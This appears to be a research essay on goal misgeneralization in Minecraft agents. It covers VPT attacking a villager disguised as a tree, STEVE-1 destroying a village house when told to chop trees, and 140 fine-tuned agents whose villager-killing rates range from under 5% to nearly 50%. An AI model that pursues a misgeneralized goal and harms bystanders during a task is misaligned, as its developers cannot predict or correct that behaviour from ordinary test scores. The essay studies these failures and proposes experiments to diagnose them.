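Giving the agent wood in advance would be a better test. Researchers could start it with a stone pickaxe and enough planks and sticks for the rest of the task, then place it near a real tree in some runs and a villager-tree in others. If it passes the tree but attacks the villager, that supports the wrong-goal reading. If it ignores both, its attacks on the villager probably depended on needing wood. If it chops the tree, the test fails, because the agent would be collecting wood from habit.

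The dispute is partly about definitions. Shah and colleagues attribute goals from behaviour alone, so they could count confusing one object with another as goal misgeneralization if the agent performed some identifiable task well. But the cause affects which remedy to try first. If the agent cannot tell villagers from trunks, it needs a better view of them or more pictures of them in training. VPT receives the screen shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, so a distant villager is only a small patch of brown. If the agent can tell them apart but attacks both, clearer pictures will not help, and its training has to include scenes where hitting a brown column does not yield wood.

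Perception also partly explained an earlier example of a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It tended to choose the gem, as if its goal were a colour and not a shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek later trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and ran them for more than 10 million episodes (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). The agents had learned to detect the goal object through one of the three colour channels (red, green and blue) that make up each pixel, and which channel they used was arbitrary. The apparent preference for yellow was partly a shortcut for finding the object on the screen, and it could change with the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training.

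### STEVE-1 in a village

Jucys and colleagues also briefly tried STEVE-1 to see whether another agent made similar mistakes. When they told it to "chop trees" in a village, it ran to a house and spent several minutes destroying it. They report that they got this behaviour easily.

This is even harder to classify than the villager case. Many village houses are built partly of logs and planks, so the agent may have collected real wood, which would satisfy someone who wanted wood but not someone who wanted a tree cut down. STEVE-1's goal is also a vector representing a short video clip, and up close, a log breaking in a wall looks much like one breaking in a trunk. The agent may have accurately followed a goal vector that no longer specified trees. Placing a house and a tree at equal distances from the agent, with a stone house in some runs, would show whether it prefers houses, wood or whatever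 is nearest.

*STEVE-1* lists a related mistake among its agent's most common. When prompted with a video of someone punching a cow, the agent may run to the nearest animal and punch that instead. The researchers relate this to goal misgeneralization, but they note that if no cow is nearby, punching another animal is closely related and may be better than doing nothing. It is a fault when the agent could have reached a cow.

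They think this flexibility probably comes from MineCLIP's vectors. That would make sense if clips of people punching different animals produce similar vectors, because the policy may then be receiving almost the same goal for a cow as for a sheep. One way to test this would be to check whether the agent confuses two animals more often when their vectors are closer together.

The researchers also believe that misgeneralization declines with more training data. When asked to look up and punch a tree for wood, a model trained on less data often looked up and punched the air, while a model trained on more data walked to a tree first. This is one example, and the first model may have punched the air because it lacked the skill to approach trees. The researchers call for closer measurement.

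### 140 agents from one pretrained model

Jucys and colleagues studied one version of one agent, and compared themselves to "a behavioral biology lab with a single rat". They expected that retraining VPT with different random numbers might produce agents that responded differently to the villager-tree.

In 2026, *MultiSTEVE-1s* tested a version of this idea with 140 agents. The researchers fine-tuned VPT with the STEVE-1 method, using the same settings each time and varying only the randomness of training. They also saved more than 1,000 checkpoints (copies of the agents at different stages of training) so that others can see when a behaviour appears.

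In some runs, everything was random, including the initial values of new weights and the training data. Others differed only in the least significant bit of a single initial weight. In the common 32-bit format, flipping that bit changes the weight by at most about one part in eight million. Yet the agents that started with only this difference behaved almost as differently from one another as the agents trained with full randomness.

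This is surprising, but it has precedent. Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues found in *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) that even extremely small changes during an early "chaotic" phase of training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge. The same changes have much less effect later. An altered weight slightly changes the first update, so every weight is slightly different at the next one, and the differences grow from there.

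The 140 agents were similarly capable on familiar tasks but differed much more in how they treated villagers. In one setting, one agent killed villagers less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50% of the time. A developer could not have predicted from ordinary test scores which of the two was more dangerous to villagers.

The significance of this gap depends on the number of episodes per agent, because the highest and lowest of 140 results will differ by luck alone. Suppose every agent had a 20% chance of killing the villager in each episode, and each played 20 episodes. On average, one or two agents would never kill him, and one or two would kill him in at least nine episodes (45%). With 100 episodes each, a gap from under 5% to nearly 50% would be practically impossible by chance.

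Even a real gap in killing may come from a smaller difference in how the agents behave from moment to moment. Killing a villager takes about 20 punches. If an agent continues after each punch with probability q, then it kills him with probability

P(kill) = q^20

This leaves out runs where the agent never attacks, and treats each decision as independent. A 5% death rate then requires q to be about 86%, and a 50% rate about 97%. The two agents could mistake the villager for a tree equally often and differ mainly in how soon they give up. Researchers could check this by counting first punches as well as deaths. If both agents attack equally often, chance has affected their persistence more than their choice of target.

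*MultiSTEVE-1s* also reports that several of VPT's attention heads, the parts of the network that select which frames to use, kept their roles after fine-tuning. However, their attention to the same important frame could vary substantially in strength between agents and between checkpoints. An explanation of what a head does may therefore still apply to a retrained agent, but the strength of its attention may need to be measured again.

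Some results depend less on the training run. *VLA-Retain* (2026) fine-tuned two robot models, X-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT, to cope with new camera views, using three random seeds for each, and then tested them under other kinds of change. X-VLA got worse with every seed, by 4.0, 5.0 and 7.1 percentage points, while OpenVLA-OFT improved with every seed, by 1.9, 3.8 and 1.2 points. Three seeds are few, but their consistency gives some reason to trust the contrast between the two models.

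Most experiments with Minecraft agents, including Baker and colleagues' reward training, use a single training run for each method. This may not matter much when agents differ greatly on the tasks they trained for. But *MultiSTEVE-1s* suggests that a comparison of two agents' behaviour in unusual scenes may largely reflect the random numbers used in each training run. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* raises the same concern about larger models, which would cost too much to retrain many times.

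### Does human play give an agent human goals?

These results also bear on a possible argument for pretraining on human play, which is that it should give an agent roughly human goals as well as human skills. The argument depends on four claims:

1. Recordings of people playing reflect human goals, such as getting wood from trees and leaving villagers alone.
2. A policy that predicts this play well acquires those goals, or something that leads to the same behaviour.
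3. What the policy has acquired also guides it in scenes unlike the recordings.
4. Later training does not remove or distort it.

Mistaking a villager for a tree is mainly evidence against the claim about unfamiliar scenes. A person might make the same mistake from far away, but would very probably notice it up close. VPT reproduced much of what people do in ordinary forests, but this did not ensure that it would respond as a person would when a villager stood where a trunk would be.

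*MultiSTEVE-1s* strengthens the objection. All 140 agents started from the same pretrained model, so differences in pretraining cannot explain why one killed villagers far more often than another. What VPT had learned from people did not fix this behaviour, so chance events in fine-tuning could change it. This also weakens the claim that later training leaves human-like behaviour in place, because a short fine-tuning stage with the same settings could lead to either result.

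A separate problem with the claim that recordings reflect human goals is that some players kill villagers for fun, and many rob their chests, as VPT's prior also did. An agent that imitated these players perfectly would not always spare villagers. The results are weaker evidence about whether a policy acquires goals by predicting play, since an agent could acquire the goal of getting wood and still misidentify a trunk.

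The scene is artificial. Players never meet a villager held in place by invisible blocks under a tree with no trunk, so human play could hardly have prepared the agent for it. The agent's mistake is therefore compatible with a more modest claim, that human play teaches sensible habits for common situations. The phantom crafting in *AI Finds A Way* supports that claim, but suggests that it also matters what the people in the recordings were doing. Both starting models had learned from people, but only the early-game model kept agents away from the glitch.

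It is also unclear whether the villager attacks came from human play. After learning from people, the agent practised at length with a reward that started with collecting logs. An agent that quickly attacks whenever it sees leaves above something brown will usually get its first log sooner. Reinforcement learning may therefore have strengthened a weak tendency learned from people, or created the tendency itself. This was possible because the penalty for drifting from the policy it had learned from people weakened during training.

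Since Baker and colleagues released their models, researchers could compare the prior, the early-game version and the reward-trained version in the same scene. The prior goes to trees less consistently, so the useful measure is how each version treats the villager-tree compared with a real one:

relative attack rate = P(attack | villager-tree) / P(attack | real tree)

If this ratio is already high in the prior, the mistake probably came from imitation, but if it rises only after the reward training, that training is the more likely cause. Jucys and colleagues say one run takes roughly 15 minutes of processor time, so 100 runs of each version in both scenes would take about 150 hours.

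Comparing stages in this way would not show how one stage affects the next. Brown and Young (2026) studied that question in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using over 100 sequences of training tasks and over 250 unfamiliar environments. They identify salient features as one driver of what agents do in those environments. Leaves above a brown column may be such a feature for VPT. But Brown and Young's agents learned by reinforcement learning, so a similar study for Minecraft would also have to vary the human recordings used in the first stage of training.
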